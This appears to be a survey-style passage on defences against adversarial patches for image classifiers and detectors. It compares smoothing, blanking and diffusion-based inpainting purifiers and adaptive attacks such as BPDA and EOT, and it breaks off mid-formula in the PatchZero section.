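# Inpainting and generative purification as defences against adversarial patches

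## Adversarial patches and defences that repair the image

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker sets freely to make a computer-vision model err. Outside the laboratory it is usually a printed sticker laid on a table, glued to a road sign or worn on a shirt. The model may be a classifier, which gives the whole image one label, or a detector, which draws boxes around the objects in it. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) introduced the attack in *Adversarial Patch*. They photographed a banana on a table, and VGG16, a standard image classifier, labelled the image "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a small printed sticker on the table, VGG16 labelled the new image "toaster" with 99% confidence.

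One family of defences repairs the image before it reaches the model. A program called a purifier estimates which pixels belong to the patch, alters them and passes the result to a classifier or detector, known as the downstream model. The appeal is largely practical, since an operator can put a purifier in front of a working model without changing it. The main alternative, adversarial training, means retraining the model on attacked images. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *DiffPAD* that models trained this way against patches usually do well only against the attacks used in training.

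Researchers disagree about how thorough the repair should be, and about whether any repair holds up once the attacker knows it is there.

### The attack as a formula

Write x for the clean image, δ for the attacker's content, and A for a mask that equals 1 on the patch and 0 everywhere else. The attacked image is

x_adv = (1 − A) ⊙ x + A ⊙ δ

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Under the patch nothing of the original remains, and outside it every pixel keeps its value. A 224 × 224 image, a common input size for classifiers, has 50,176 pixels. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model*, set the patch at 5% of the image in their main tests, which at this size comes to about 2,500 pixels, or a 50 × 50 square. With three colour channels, the attacker has some 7,500 numbers to choose, each anywhere in the valid range.

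Most research on adversarial examples assumes that the attacker, unlike one using a patch, can change every pixel but only slightly, typically by no more than 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1 (8 brightness levels out of 256). *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversarial example as an input that changes the model's answer but not a human annotator's. Faint perturbations leave the annotator's answer unchanged because they are invisible, whereas a patch is visible but doesn't stop a person from recognising the object in the image, such as a banana.

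The difference matters most in the physical world. Faint perturbations made by the standard methods often lose their effect when the viewpoint, the lighting or the camera noise changes, as Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, point out. Nor can an attacker on a street adjust every pixel that a passing car's camera will record. A sticker is easy to place, and the attacker can design it in advance to survive a range of conditions. Brown and colleagues did so by pasting the patch p into random training images x at random locations l, under random scalings and rotations t, and adjusting its pixels by gradient descent to maximise

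E[ log P(target label | x with t(p) pasted at l) ]

Because the average runs over many images, the finished patch works against backgrounds that the attacker has never seen.

### Four attacks that recur in the tests

Later authors call this original attack AdvP. It optimises the patch's pixel values, and testers place the patch at random.

Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) used a smaller patch in *LaVAN*. It measures 42 × 42 pixels on a 299 × 299 image, about 2% of the area, and sits near a corner, off the main object. They trained it to raise the score of the target class and lower that of the original class. A patch tuned to one image and one position failed when moved by a single pixel. When they trained across many images and positions and kept the pixel values within the normal range, the patch still caused misclassification in 78.9% of attempts on new images. The classifier's gradients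 on attacked images were often largest outside the patch. This is a problem for defences that look for patches in saliency maps, which mark the pixels with the most influence on the output.

Li and Ji (2021) optimise the patch's position as well as its pattern. Their Generative Dynamic Patch Attack (GDPA) trains a generator network that takes an image and returns both in a single pass. On the ImageNet dataset of labelled photographs, they reported a 96.3% success rate with patches covering 1% of the pixels.

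Region based Heuristic Differential Evolution (RHDE), described in *Adversarial Sticker* (Wei, Guo and Yu, 2021), takes a real sticker of the kind sold in shops and searches only for where to put it and at what angle, without changing its pixels. The search is evolutionary and needs only the scores the model returns for each query, not access to its internals. It works because good positions cluster. On two face datasets, more than 96% of the faces that a sticker could disguise had their successful positions grouped in one or a few areas. RHDE stickers are naturalistic patches, meaning patches that look like ordinary pictures. Even a picture may be unnecessary, since *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) describes attacks with a plain black or white sticker in the same place on every road sign.

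The attacks differ greatly in strength. Wei, Kang and colleagues ran all four against two undefended classifiers, the convolutional network Inception-v3 and the transformer Swin-S, on images that both had classified correctly.

| Attack | What the attacker optimises | Accuracy left, Inception-v3 | Accuracy left, Swin-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvP | pixel values | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| LaVAN | pixel values | 8.2% | 3.5% |
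| GDPA | pixel values and position | 64.8% | 78.1% |
| RHDE | position and rotation of a real sticker | 39.8% | 51.6% |

GDPA does far less damage here than in Li and Ji's own experiments, even though the patches are larger. The choice of classifier probably explains part of the gap. Fu and colleagues also found GDPA weak against recent architectures, but they chose it for a face-recognition test because it had worked well against the older VGG networks. A defence that scores 75% against GDPA on Inception-v3 has therefore recovered about ten percentage points of accuracy, whereas the same score against AdvP would mean it had recovered 75.

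### Locating the patch and filling the hole

A repair defence has two steps. Localization estimates which pixels belong to the patch and produces a mask M. The fill then replaces those pixels with some new content r, so that the purifier g computes

g(x) = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ r

This exploits the fact that all the adversarial content lies inside A. A mask that covered the patch exactly would remove it completely, whatever r is, and the only loss would be the content the patch had hidden. Real masks miss some patch pixels and cover some clean ones, so the choice of fill affects more than the hidden content.

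The mildest approach softens the suspect region without trying to replace it fully. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018), by Naseer, Khan and Porikli, is a standard example, which damps the sharp pixel-to-pixel changes that optimised patches tend to contain. Classical inpainting, which fills a hole from the colours around it, is a similar method. These methods need little computation, and a false alarm does little harm because the region stays roughly as it was. However, a strong patch may still work after the region is softened or filled.

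Blanking is a more drastic defence that sets every masked pixel to one fixed colour, such as black or the dataset's mean, usually after a trained network has drawn the mask. This removes everything the attacker put under the mask without adding invented content. But if the patch covered the part of the object that identified it, the downstream model has to recognise the object without that part.

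Some defences remove the patch and use a generative model to fill the hole with plausible content. DIFFender, by Wei, Kang and colleagues, and DiffPAD both do this. Fu and colleagues argue that filling the hole gives the classifier useful context and keeps it from treating a blank square as part of the scene. However, the generated content is a guess, and producing it takes time.

### How diffusion models rebuild an image

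The generative models in question are diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into pictures by reversing a gradual corruption. The corruption has a closed form. Starting from a clean image x₀, the noisy version at step t is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ε is random Gaussian noise and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t runs from 1 to the last step T. At ᾱ_t = 0.25, for instance, the picture has half its original amplitude and the noise has a weight of 0.87. During training a neural network ε_θ receives x_t and learns to predict the noise that went into it.

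There are two ways to get back to a clean image. The quick one solves the formula above for x₀ and puts the network's prediction in place of the true noise:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t)) / √ᾱ_t

This one-step estimate takes a single run of the network. It tends to be blurry, because many clean images could have produced the same noisy one and the estimate falls somewhere between them. Full reverse sampling starts from noise and works from step T down to step 0, removing a little noise each time and usually adding a small amount of fresh randomness. The result is sharp, but the network must run once per step, and two runs on the same input give different pictures. Inpainting uses the same procedure, guided at every step by the pixels outside the mask so that the new content fits its surroundings. DIFFender uses the one-step estimate to find the patch and full reverse sampling to paint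 over it.

DiffPure, an earlier purifier built against faint perturbations, adds noise to the whole picture to drown out fine detail, then denoises it, without locating the patch. Wei, Kang and colleagues found no noise level at which this worked against patches. Low levels left the patch intact, and levels high enough to remove it also destroyed the structure of the rest of the picture. With DiffPure as the defence, Inception-v3 kept only 10.5% accuracy against AdvP. The attack was adaptive, so some of that failure may be due to DiffPure's exposure to gradients, but the visual comparison also suggests that a patch is too strong a signal to remove this way without damaging the background.

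### How the tests keep score

Clean accuracy is the downstream model's accuracy on unattacked images with the defence on, and robust accuracy is its accuracy on attacked images with the defence on. Both need to be reported alongside the model's accuracy without the defence. For clean accuracy, the difference shows how much the defence lowers accuracy when there is no attack.

Some papers report an undefended clean accuracy of 100% because they test only on images that the classifier already gets right. Wei, Kang and colleagues evaluated DIFFender on 512 such images. Inception-v3 is right on about 78% of the full ImageNet dataset, so DIFFender's clean accuracy of 91.4% on the selected images would correspond to roughly 71% overall (0.78 × 0.914), ignoring any images that the repair turns from wrong to right. Fu and colleagues use both conventions. Their main ImageNet comparison lists ConvNeXt,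 a recent convolutional classifier, at 83.9% with no defence, while their adaptive-attack comparison reuses DIFFender's figures, including the 100%. Percentages from the two settings are not comparable. With only 512 images, an accuracy near 72% also has a standard error of about two points, so a narrow lead of one defence over another may be chance.

Object detectors are usually evaluated by AP@0.5, the average precision at an overlap threshold of 0.5. A predicted box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. The score averages precision (the share of predicted boxes that are correct) over all levels of recall (the share of real objects found).

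Mean intersection over union (mIoU), the same overlap ratio averaged over images, measures localization. It runs from 0 to 1, and a small misalignment can lower it considerably. If the true patch is a 50 × 50 square and the estimated mask is the right size but sits five pixels too far right and five too low, the two share 2,025 pixels out of a combined 2,975, for a score of 0.68. The mask leaves 475 of the attacker's pixels uncovered along two edges of the patch.

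Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, measures how closely the repaired image matches the clean one. On a 0-to-1 pixel scale it equals 10 · log₁₀(1/MSE), where MSE is the mean squared difference between the two images. A PSNR of 20 dB means a typical pixel error of 0.1, and 26 dB means about 0.05. A high PSNR does not guarantee a correct label, and a classifier may still label an image correctly when a black square covers the patch, even though the square looks little like the original content.

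### Attacking through the purifier

Sceptics see a purifier as one more component to attack, because anyone who knows about the repair can design a patch that gets past it. An attack built with full knowledge of a defence and optimised against it is called adaptive. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) is the classic warning. It examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference that claimed to withstand fully informed attackers. Seven owed their apparent strength to gradients that were useless to the attacker, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one in part. All nine dealt with faint perturbations, so the count does not carry over directly to patches. The paper's more general point does apply to them, that a defender has to rule out every attack because an attacker needs only one that works.

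Attackers improve a patch by following the gradient of a loss L, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. With a purifier g in front of the downstream model f, the chain rule gives

∇ₓ L(f(g(x))) = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z)), evaluated at z = g(x)

The right-hand factor is the gradient of the undefended model, evaluated at the repaired image. J_g is the purifier's Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output pixel changes with each input pixel. The attacker computes the product, discards the entries outside the patch, takes a small step on δ and repeats.

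Blanking shows how this can fail. The fill is constant and the mask comes from a hard threshold, so a tiny change in the input almost never alters the mask. The rates in J_g are therefore zero for pixels inside it. Once the mask covers the patch, the attacker's gradient is zero on every pixel the attacker controls. This shows only that small steps have no effect, and a larger change might well evade the threshold and leave the patch exposed. Diffusion purifiers add two other obstacles. Each run draws different noise, which makes the gradient random, and a long chain of denoising steps can make gradients vanish or explode.

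Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) lets an attacker target a purifier whose Jacobian J_g is useless for the attack. The attacker runs the real purifier in the forward pass, so that the loss reflects the true defence, and replaces J_g with the Jacobian of a smooth stand-in h in the backward pass. In the simplest version, h is the identity function, so the attacker uses the model's own gradient at the repaired image. The gradients are slightly wrong and the attack needs more steps, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that they usually still lead to a working adversarial example. Using the stand-in in the forward pass as well was much less effective or failed altogether.

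Attacks on diffusion purifiers also usually substitute the identity for the purifier when computing gradients, because exact gradients through the whole chain take too much time and memory (*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, 2025). This assumes that g(x) ≈ x, which is reasonable for a purifier that removes faint noise. The assumption fails for a purifier that cuts out a patch and paints over the area, and it fails on exactly the pixels the attacker controls. The gradient at those pixels shows how to improve the painted content and has little to do with the patch underneath. Good robust accuracy against identity BPDA is therefore weaker evidence for a repair defence than for a denoiser. Fu and colleagues used identity BPDA in their adaptive tests of DiffPAD. Wei, Kang and colleagues also used BPDA and added a separate approximation for the thresholding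 step in DIFFender.

Randomness calls for a different tool, Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues devised it for physical objects, averaging over simulated viewpoints and lighting until a 3D-printed turtle came out as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Against a randomised defence, the attacker averages over the defence's own random draws in the same way:

∇ₓ E[L(f(g(x)))] ≈ (1/K) · Σₖ ∇ₓ L(f(gₖ(x)))

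where g₁ to g_K are K independent runs of the purifier. The noise in the estimate shrinks with the square root of K, and the cost grows in proportion to K. An attack of 100 steps with K = 20 already needs 2,000 purifier runs for one image, and if the purifier is a diffusion model, each run may involve many passes through a large network. The expense tempts evaluators to use few samples and few steps, and a defence can look robust simply because the attack stopped early.

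## The case for simple repair: smoothing and classical inpainting

Patches optimised without constraints rarely look like photographs. Their neighbouring pixels jump between unrelated colours, and they contain more fine detail than an area of road or wall of the same size. Between 2018 and 2023, several groups built defences on this observation. They reasoned that a short computation could find a statistically unusual patch and ordinary image repair could disarm it, without retraining the downstream model. The repair could be rough, because it only had to stop the model from responding to the patch.

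The methods below are historical, the latest dating from 2023, but the idea behind them is still in use. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) cites high entropy, roughly the amount of unpredictable detail in a region, as the reason patches are easy to locate and remove. Lightweight defences also keep appearing, such as *PatchBlock* (2026), which is meant for small embedded devices.

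### Digital Watermarking: finding the patch through the model

*On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking* (Hayes, 2018) compares a patch to a watermark stamped on the image by the attacker. Removing a watermark is an inpainting problem, which is called non-blind if the defender already knows which pixels to replace and blind if the defender has to find them.

For the non-blind case Hayes used an algorithm by Alexandru Telea that favours speed over fidelity. It fills a pixel u on the rim of the hole from the known pixels v within a small radius:

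I(u) = Σᵥ w(u,v) · [I(v) + ∇I(v) · (u − v)] / Σᵥ w(u,v)

The bracketed term extends the colour at v along its local slope to u, giving one estimate for u. The formula averages these estimates with weights w. The algorithm fills the rim of the hole first, then moves one layer inwards and repeats until the hole is full. This continues the surroundings smoothly but adds no texture or object parts, so it doesn't restore a wheel hidden under the patch.

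Simple repair often worked when Hayes tested it on 400 ImageNet images. When LaVAN patches covered 2% of the image, the repair restored the right label for 99.0% of the attacked images on the classifier VGG-19. That fell to 88.0% for patches covering 10% and 68.5% for patches covering 25%. On a 224 × 224 input, a patch covering 25% is a 112 × 112 square, and its centre is 56 pixels from the nearest pixel outside the patch.

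In practice no attacker hands over the mask. Hayes's blind version builds one in five steps:

1. Compute a saliency map for the predicted label by guided backpropagation, which traces the output back to the input pixels and drops negative signals on the way.
2. Keep only the pixels above a threshold.
3. Apply dilation, which switches on every pixel next to one that is on, and erosion, which switches off every pixel next to one that is off. The pair closes small holes inside a cluster without enlarging the cluster much.
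4. Discard clusters below a minimum area.
5. Turn the pixels under the remaining clusters black.

Because of the last step, the only realistic version of Digital Watermarking blanks the patch instead of inpainting it, although later authors often group it with the repair methods. It worked well on small, strong patches. On VGG-19 it restored 98.0% of images attacked with LaVAN patches that covered 2% of the area and pushed the classifier to 90% confidence in a chosen wrong label. Against LaVAN attacks that stopped as soon as the classifier gave a wrong label, it restored only 63.0%. Hayes attributed this to the method's dependence on a strong gradient signal, which a barely successful patch doesn't produce. At 25% of the area, the blind version restored between 6% and 15%, depending on the attack. The black fill and the mask errors both contribute to the gap between the blind and non-blind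 results, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

The larger drawback was lower accuracy on clean images. A saliency map of an unattacked photograph peaks on the object itself, so the defence blacks out pixels needed to classify it. Hayes reported that it misclassified 12% of clean images, lowering VGG-19's accuracy from 74.2% to 65.4%. In *Local Gradients Smoothing*, Naseer, Khan and Porikli tested the defence on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and Inception-v3's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 52.8%. Accuracy with the defence was higher, at 67.7%, when the images had a LaVAN patch near the border, because the saliency then peaked on the patch.

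*Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2021) belongs next to Digital Watermarking, although it is sometimes listed with the classical repair methods because it inpaints. Like Digital Watermarking, it starts from the model's saliency map rather than from pixel statistics. It smooths the map with a wide averaging filter, draws a box around the peak, and pastes the contents of the box into the least important region of each of two other images. If the model then gives both images the original image's label, the box very probably holds a patch. This test deals with the clean-image problem directly, because a pasted piece of a real object rarely determines another image's label. *Jujutsu* then fills the box using a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trained against a second network that learns to tell its output from real images.

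On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues reported 77.5% robust accuracy with 1.7% false alarms. The generator can still fill in the wrong content, however. The same procedure left accuracy at 95.5% on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, but at only 64.6% on a face dataset, where the generator has to draw the features of one particular person. The pasting test also relies on patches that work on any image, so it would probably miss a patch tuned to one picture and one position, like those that Karmon and colleagues disabled with a one-pixel shift.

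### Local Gradients Smoothing: finding the patch in the pixels

Naseer, Khan and Porikli dropped the model from the search altogether. In their method, Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS), the only evidence is how abruptly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. For each pixel they compute the gradient magnitude

‖∇x(a,b)‖ = √( (∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)² )

where a and b are the horizontal and vertical directions. They then rescale it over the whole image, so that the flattest point gets 0 and the sharpest gets 1:

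g(x) = (‖∇x‖ − ‖∇x‖_min) / (‖∇x‖_max − ‖∇x‖_min)

Suppressing every sharp edge in the picture would damage clean images, so they add a filter. They cut the gradient map into 15 × 15 blocks that overlap by 5 pixels and set g to 0 throughout any block whose mean is not above 0.1. Finally they scale down the pixels that remain flagged:

T(x) = x ⊙ (1 − λ · g(x))

with λ = 2.3 in the main setting and the product λ · g clipped to the range 0 to 1.

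For example, suppose a grey-scale block of 225 pixels lies inside a patch, with brightness running from 0 to 1. The image's gradients already range from 0 at its flattest point to 1 at its sharpest, so the rescaling changes nothing. The block's pixels divide equally into three kinds.

| Kind of pixel | Brightness before | Change across | Change down | g | λ · g, clipped | Brightness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
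| Sharp | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Moderate | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Flat | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

The mean of g is 0.23, which exceeds the 0.1 threshold, so the scaling applies to the block. It turns every pixel with g above 0.43 black, including the sharp pixels, where 2.3 × 0.50 exceeds 1. Average brightness in the block falls from 0.60 to 0.24. The operation therefore darkens more than it smooths, leaving the patch as a dim, speckled area in which the flat parts keep their old colours.

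The block filter protects some ordinary edges but not others. If one sharp edge crosses a plain wall, a block might have 15 pixels with g = 0.8 and 210 with g = 0.02. The mean is then 0.072, and LGS leaves the block unchanged. A cable against the sky has an edge on each side, which doubles the sharp pixels to 30 and raises the mean to 0.124, so LGS would black out both edges.

Naseer and colleagues tested LGS on Inception-v3 with the full ImageNet validation set. They placed LaVAN patches at random along the image borders and optimised each against the undefended classifier. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent.

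| Defence | No attack | 42 × 42 patch (2%) | 60 × 60 patch (4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 11.0 | 0.8 |
| LGS, λ = 2.3 | 71.1 | 70.9 | 69.4 |
| LGS, λ = 1.5 | 72.7 | 67.7 | 55.7 |
| Digital Watermarking | 52.8 | 67.7 | 64.6 |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 | 70.6 | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| JPEG compression, quality 30 | 70.0 | 45.0 | 22.0 |

The median filter result may be the best support for this approach. The filter replaces every pixel in the image with the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, without locating the patch, yet it restored accuracy from 11.0% to 63.9%. Much of the attack evidently depended on fine detail that this simple operation destroys. LGS did better still, and its accuracy barely fell as the patch grew, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by about 4.5 points. A smaller λ reduced that loss but gave much weaker protection against the larger patch.

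The set-up favoured the defence. Patches on the border hide little of the object, so there is little content to lose, and the attacker didn't know about the defence. LGS also held up best against an informed attacker in the paper's own test, although adaptive attacks later broke both LGS and Digital Watermarking. LGS scored 90.5% against the original toaster patch at about 10% of the area, but on only 1,000 chosen images.

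LGS did worse in outside tests with uninformed attackers. Chen and colleagues ran it with its published settings on ImageNet, against patches that covered 5% to 7% of the image at random positions. It reached 53.9% robust accuracy with 12.1% false alarms. The patches were larger, could land on the object and had to work on every image, and the classifier was different, so the drop has several possible causes. Still, the result suggests that the 70% in the original paper is close to a best case.

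### Jedi: entropy and a learned patch shape

A hand-set threshold on gradients can't tell a patch from a hedge. One way forward was a better statistic. Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, chose Shannon entropy, which for a window of pixels is

H = −Σₖ pₖ · log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of pixels with brightness level k. A window of one colour has entropy 0. Half black and half white gives 1 bit, and an even spread over all 256 levels gives 8 bits, the maximum for ordinary images.

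They compared 50 × 50 crops of natural photographs with crops of the same size from adversarial patches, and the patches' mean entropy was at least about 30% higher. They also ran the patch-making procedure of Brown and colleagues from a uniform starting image and tracked its entropy, which soon passed the average for natural images and came close to that of random noise. This is better evidence than a comparison of finished patches because it links the high entropy to the optimisation itself. However, the entropy distributions of patches and natural images overlap slightly, because forests and busy streets are also very detailed.

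Jedi, the defence, works in three stages. It slides a window over the image to make a map of local entropy, and keeps the windows above

threshold = μ_clean + (w_tolerance + w_image) · σ_clean

Here μ_clean and σ_clean are the mean and standard deviation of entropy in known clean images. The weight w_tolerance reflects how cautious the operator wants to be, and w_image adjusts the threshold to the individual image. For example, if the clean mean is 4 bits, the standard deviation is 1 bit and the weights sum to 1.5, the threshold is 5.5 bits. Tarchoun and colleagues made the threshold adjustable because no fixed value suited all scenes.

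The surviving windows usually cover only fragments of the patch, and some lie on ordinary edges. Jedi discards scattered fragments and passes the rest to an autoencoder, a small network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, which outputs the full shape of the mask. Tarchoun and colleagues trained it on masks in the positions, sizes and shapes they thought most likely for a patch, so the defence includes an assumption about what patches look like.

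Jedi fills the masked region using coherence transport, a classical inpainting method. Like Telea's method, it works from the rim inwards and gives each missing pixel a weighted average of the known pixels nearby, but its weights follow the direction of local edges, so a line that runs into the hole tends to continue across it. Tarchoun and colleagues argue that samples from the neighbourhood's own distribution are enough for a modern classifier, but they don't claim that the fill recovers the hidden content.

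Most of Jedi's gain came from its more accurate mask. A patch counted as found if the estimated mask overlapped the true one with an intersection over union above 0.5. Against LaVAN patches on ImageNet, Jedi found 87.2% of patches, LGS 44.5% and Jujutsu 10.9%. On Pascal VOC, they found 90.7%, 34.3% and 19.2%. After filling in the masked area, Jedi reversed up to 94% of successful attacks, compared with 75% for LGS and 65% for Jujutsu.

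The ImageNet patches were a mild attack, lowering the ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy from 74.1% to 39.3%, while stronger attacks leave a classifier near zero. The average detection rate of 90% given in the abstract covers only three of the four localization tests. In the fourth, against naturalistic patches, Jedi's detection rate was 38.8% and LGS's was 73.1%. Including that test lowers Jedi's average to 78%.

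Bunzel, Siwakoti and Klause (2023) also treated patches as high-entropy regions full of edges, so they located them by edge detection. They reported an overlap above 88% on subsets of two photograph collections. Jedi became a standard comparison. *SpaNN* (2025) turns it into an attack detector by running the classifier before and after Jedi's inpainting and reporting an attack if the label changes.

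### Image Resurfacing: many patches at once

Most of these defences were designed for a single patch. *Assist Is Just as Important as the Goal* (Sharma, Munz and Narayan, 2023) introduces Image Resurfacing, which is intended to work without assuming how many patches there are. It measures total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, and applies a standard rule for outliers.

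It cuts a 224 × 224 image into 64 blocks of 28 × 28 pixels and computes the total variation of every block, separately for red, green and blue. In each colour channel it finds the first and third quartiles of the 64 scores, Q₁ and Q₃, and flags every block above

Q₃ + 1.5 · (Q₃ − Q₁)

If the quartiles are 20 and 40, the cut-off is 70. The defence sets flagged blocks to zero, and a GAN generator fills them in. The rule runs on each colour channel separately, so a block can lose its red values but keep its green and blue, and an imperfect fill could then leave a colour cast. Sharma and colleagues call their generator rudimentary. Its main training loss, mean squared error, produces blurry fills, so they added an adversarial loss to offset this. In their own comparison, filling the blocks still worked better than leaving them black.

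They tested it on ImageNet-Patch, a public benchmark of ten patches optimised jointly against three classifiers, using those three classifiers and three others. Averaged over the six, accuracy on attacked images rose from 42.4% to 60.1%, and clean accuracy fell from 69.9% to 66.7%. The 42% improvement reported in the paper is the relative gain, and the absolute gain is 17.7 percentage points.

The test with several patches at once used 100 images, and each patch covered about 5% of the image area. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over the six classifiers.

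| Patches in the image | No defence | LGS | Image Resurfacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| 1 | 41.5 | 58.2 | 61.7 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 43.7 | 49.7 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 37.3 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 14.2 | 22.8 |

With so few images, the lead over LGS may be chance for a single patch but is probably real for three. Neither method does well against four patches, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to how much of the scene the patches cover. The outlier rule is another possible explanation. A 5% patch is a square of about 50 × 50 pixels and touches between 4 and 9 blocks, so four separate patches touch 16 to 36 of the 64. Once more than 16 blocks contain patch, the third quartile is a patch score, so the cut-off rises and the patches no longer count as outliers.

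Sharma and colleagues settled on blocks of 28 × 28 by trial. Blocks of 7 × 7 flagged too much clean texture, and blocks of 112 × 112 diluted the patch until it no longer stood out. They note that the best size depends on how large a patch the defender expects. They also photographed a joystick and a sandal with ten printed patches. The classifier's top three answers included the right one in 2 of 10 cases without the defence and in 9 of 10 with the flagged blocks blacked out. They did not test an attacker who knew about the method.

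### Chen and Wei: training the mask and the fill together

Chen and Wei (2023), in *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting*, replaced hand-chosen statistics with trained networks for both localizing and inpainting. A patch's border clashes with its surroundings, and the patch produces abnormally large values deep inside a classifier. Their localizer has one branch for each of these signs, both fed by a shared encoder. One branch predicts the patch's outline and the other its area, and the two predictions are combined to give the mask. Since a patch usually covers under 3% of the image, a network trained on plain pixel error could score well with an empty mask, so they weight errors on the patch differently from errors elsewhere.

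The inpainting network first rescales the encoder's internal values in the masked area so that their mean and standard deviation match those of a ring around it. If the masked area has mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.3 and the ring has 0.4 and 0.1, a value of 1.2 becomes (1.2 − 0.9) / 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. Further layers then generate the content. Rescaling to match the ring instead of the whole image raised accuracy in one test from 87.4% to 92.9%, presumably because the area next to a patch on a road sign is also part of the sign, while the whole image includes the sky.

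The training loss is where the design departs most from classical inpainting. Besides pixel error and a GAN term, it includes

L = Σᵢ βᵢ · ‖Vᵢ(x) − Vᵢ(x̂)‖₁

where x is the clean image, x̂ the repaired one and Vᵢ the output of layer i of a pretrained VGG19 classifier. A repaired image can be close to the original pixel by pixel and still carry a trace of the attack, and the deeper layers of a classifier amplify such traces. Chen and Wei therefore give the deeper layers larger weights βᵢ. The network learns to remove what would mislead a classifier as well as what looks wrong.

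Tests of the defence used 800 photographs of traffic signs from the GTSRB dataset, three classifiers, and patches covering 5% of the image. The attacks were AdvP, LaVAN and real stickers placed by the search method of Wei, Guo and Yu. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over the three classifiers.

| Images | No defence | Digital Watermarking | LGS | Chen and Wei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
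| Clean | 95.0 | 87.2 | 94.1 | 94.2 |
| AdvP and LaVAN | 25.3 | 45.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 |
| Real stickers | 38.3 | 48.2 | 48.6 | 80.7 |

Over all the attacks, the defence raised accuracy from 29.7% to 87.1%. The "57%" recovery in the paper's abstract and introduction is this gain in percentage points, not the share of attacks that the defence reversed. The best rival gained 37 points.

The stickers are the hardest test of the simple view. LGS recovered 47 points against optimised patches but only 10 against stickers, whose unoptimised pixels have no special excess of sharp gradients. Chen and Wei's trained defence recovered 42 points against stickers. It may have learned what a foreign object on a sign looks like, which noise statistics don't capture.

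The repaired images were also better. Chen and Wei measured PSNR and structural similarity, which compares local patterns rather than single pixels and has a maximum of 1. For AdvP patches on ResNet-50, LGS raised PSNR from 17.4 to 21.1 dB, since the dark smudge it leaves is closer on average to the original than the garish patch was. Structural similarity stayed at 0.935, because the smudge has no more of the sign's structure than the patch had. Digital Watermarking lowered it to 0.927. Chen and Wei's repair reached 28.2 dB and 0.966, and the filled area is hard to spot in their examples.

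Chen and Wei trained the network on the same kinds of attack they tested it on. It worked well when trained on AdvP and tested on LaVAN, but they report that it protects much less against patches with unfamiliar shapes or smoother edges. Their repair was also weaker on the larger images of a sign-detection task, where the signs are small and the background interferes with the fill.

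## The case for blanking: trained networks that find the patch and erase it

Chen and Wei trained one network to find the patch and another to paint over it. Other researchers think the second network is unnecessary. In their view the harm comes from the patch's own pixels, so a defence needs only an accurate mask and a fill that has little effect on the model, such as flat grey. The model can usually handle a photograph with a blank shape in it if the shape is small.

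A unit deep inside a neural network responds to a large part of the image, so a patch in one corner can change what a detector finds on the other side. *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) and *PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) both start from this effect. It is part of the case for blanking, because if the patch causes the distant errors, erasing it should remove them too, and the rest of the image needs no repair.

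A constant fill also avoids two weaknesses of inpainting. A generator can draw the wrong content, which probably explains why *Jujutsu* did badly on faces. Inpainting also fills the hole using the pixels around it, so if the mask misses a strip of the patch, the strip's colours can spread into the fill. A constant fill leaves the strip in place but does not spread its colours.

The drawback is that the defence depends on the mask. Hayes took his mask from a saliency map and lost a lot of accuracy on clean images. Later defences train a network to label each pixel as patch or clean, using images in which the patch's position is known. Chiang, Chan and Wu (2021), in *Adversarial Pixel Masking*, put such a network, MaskNet, in front of an already trained object detector. Locating the patch and then masking or inpainting it remains common. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial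 Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) calls this a prevailing paradigm, and *AntiStyler*, a fast defence for object detectors, masks pixels that have the "random" style of attack patterns.

### PatchZero: a pixel detector and a mean-colour fill

PatchZero finds the patch with PSPNet, a large network designed to divide photographs into labelled regions. PSPNet estimates the probability that each pixel has not been tampered with, and a threshold of 0.5 turns these probabilities into a binary mask. The detector sometimes misses pixels along the patch's border, so PatchZero widens the mask by a few pixels. For a patch covering 2% of a 224 × 224 image, or about 32 × 32 pixels, widening the mask by two pixels on each side erases only about 270 clean pixels, half a percent of the image.

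The repaired image is

X′ = X ⊙ M + X̄ ⊙ ¬M

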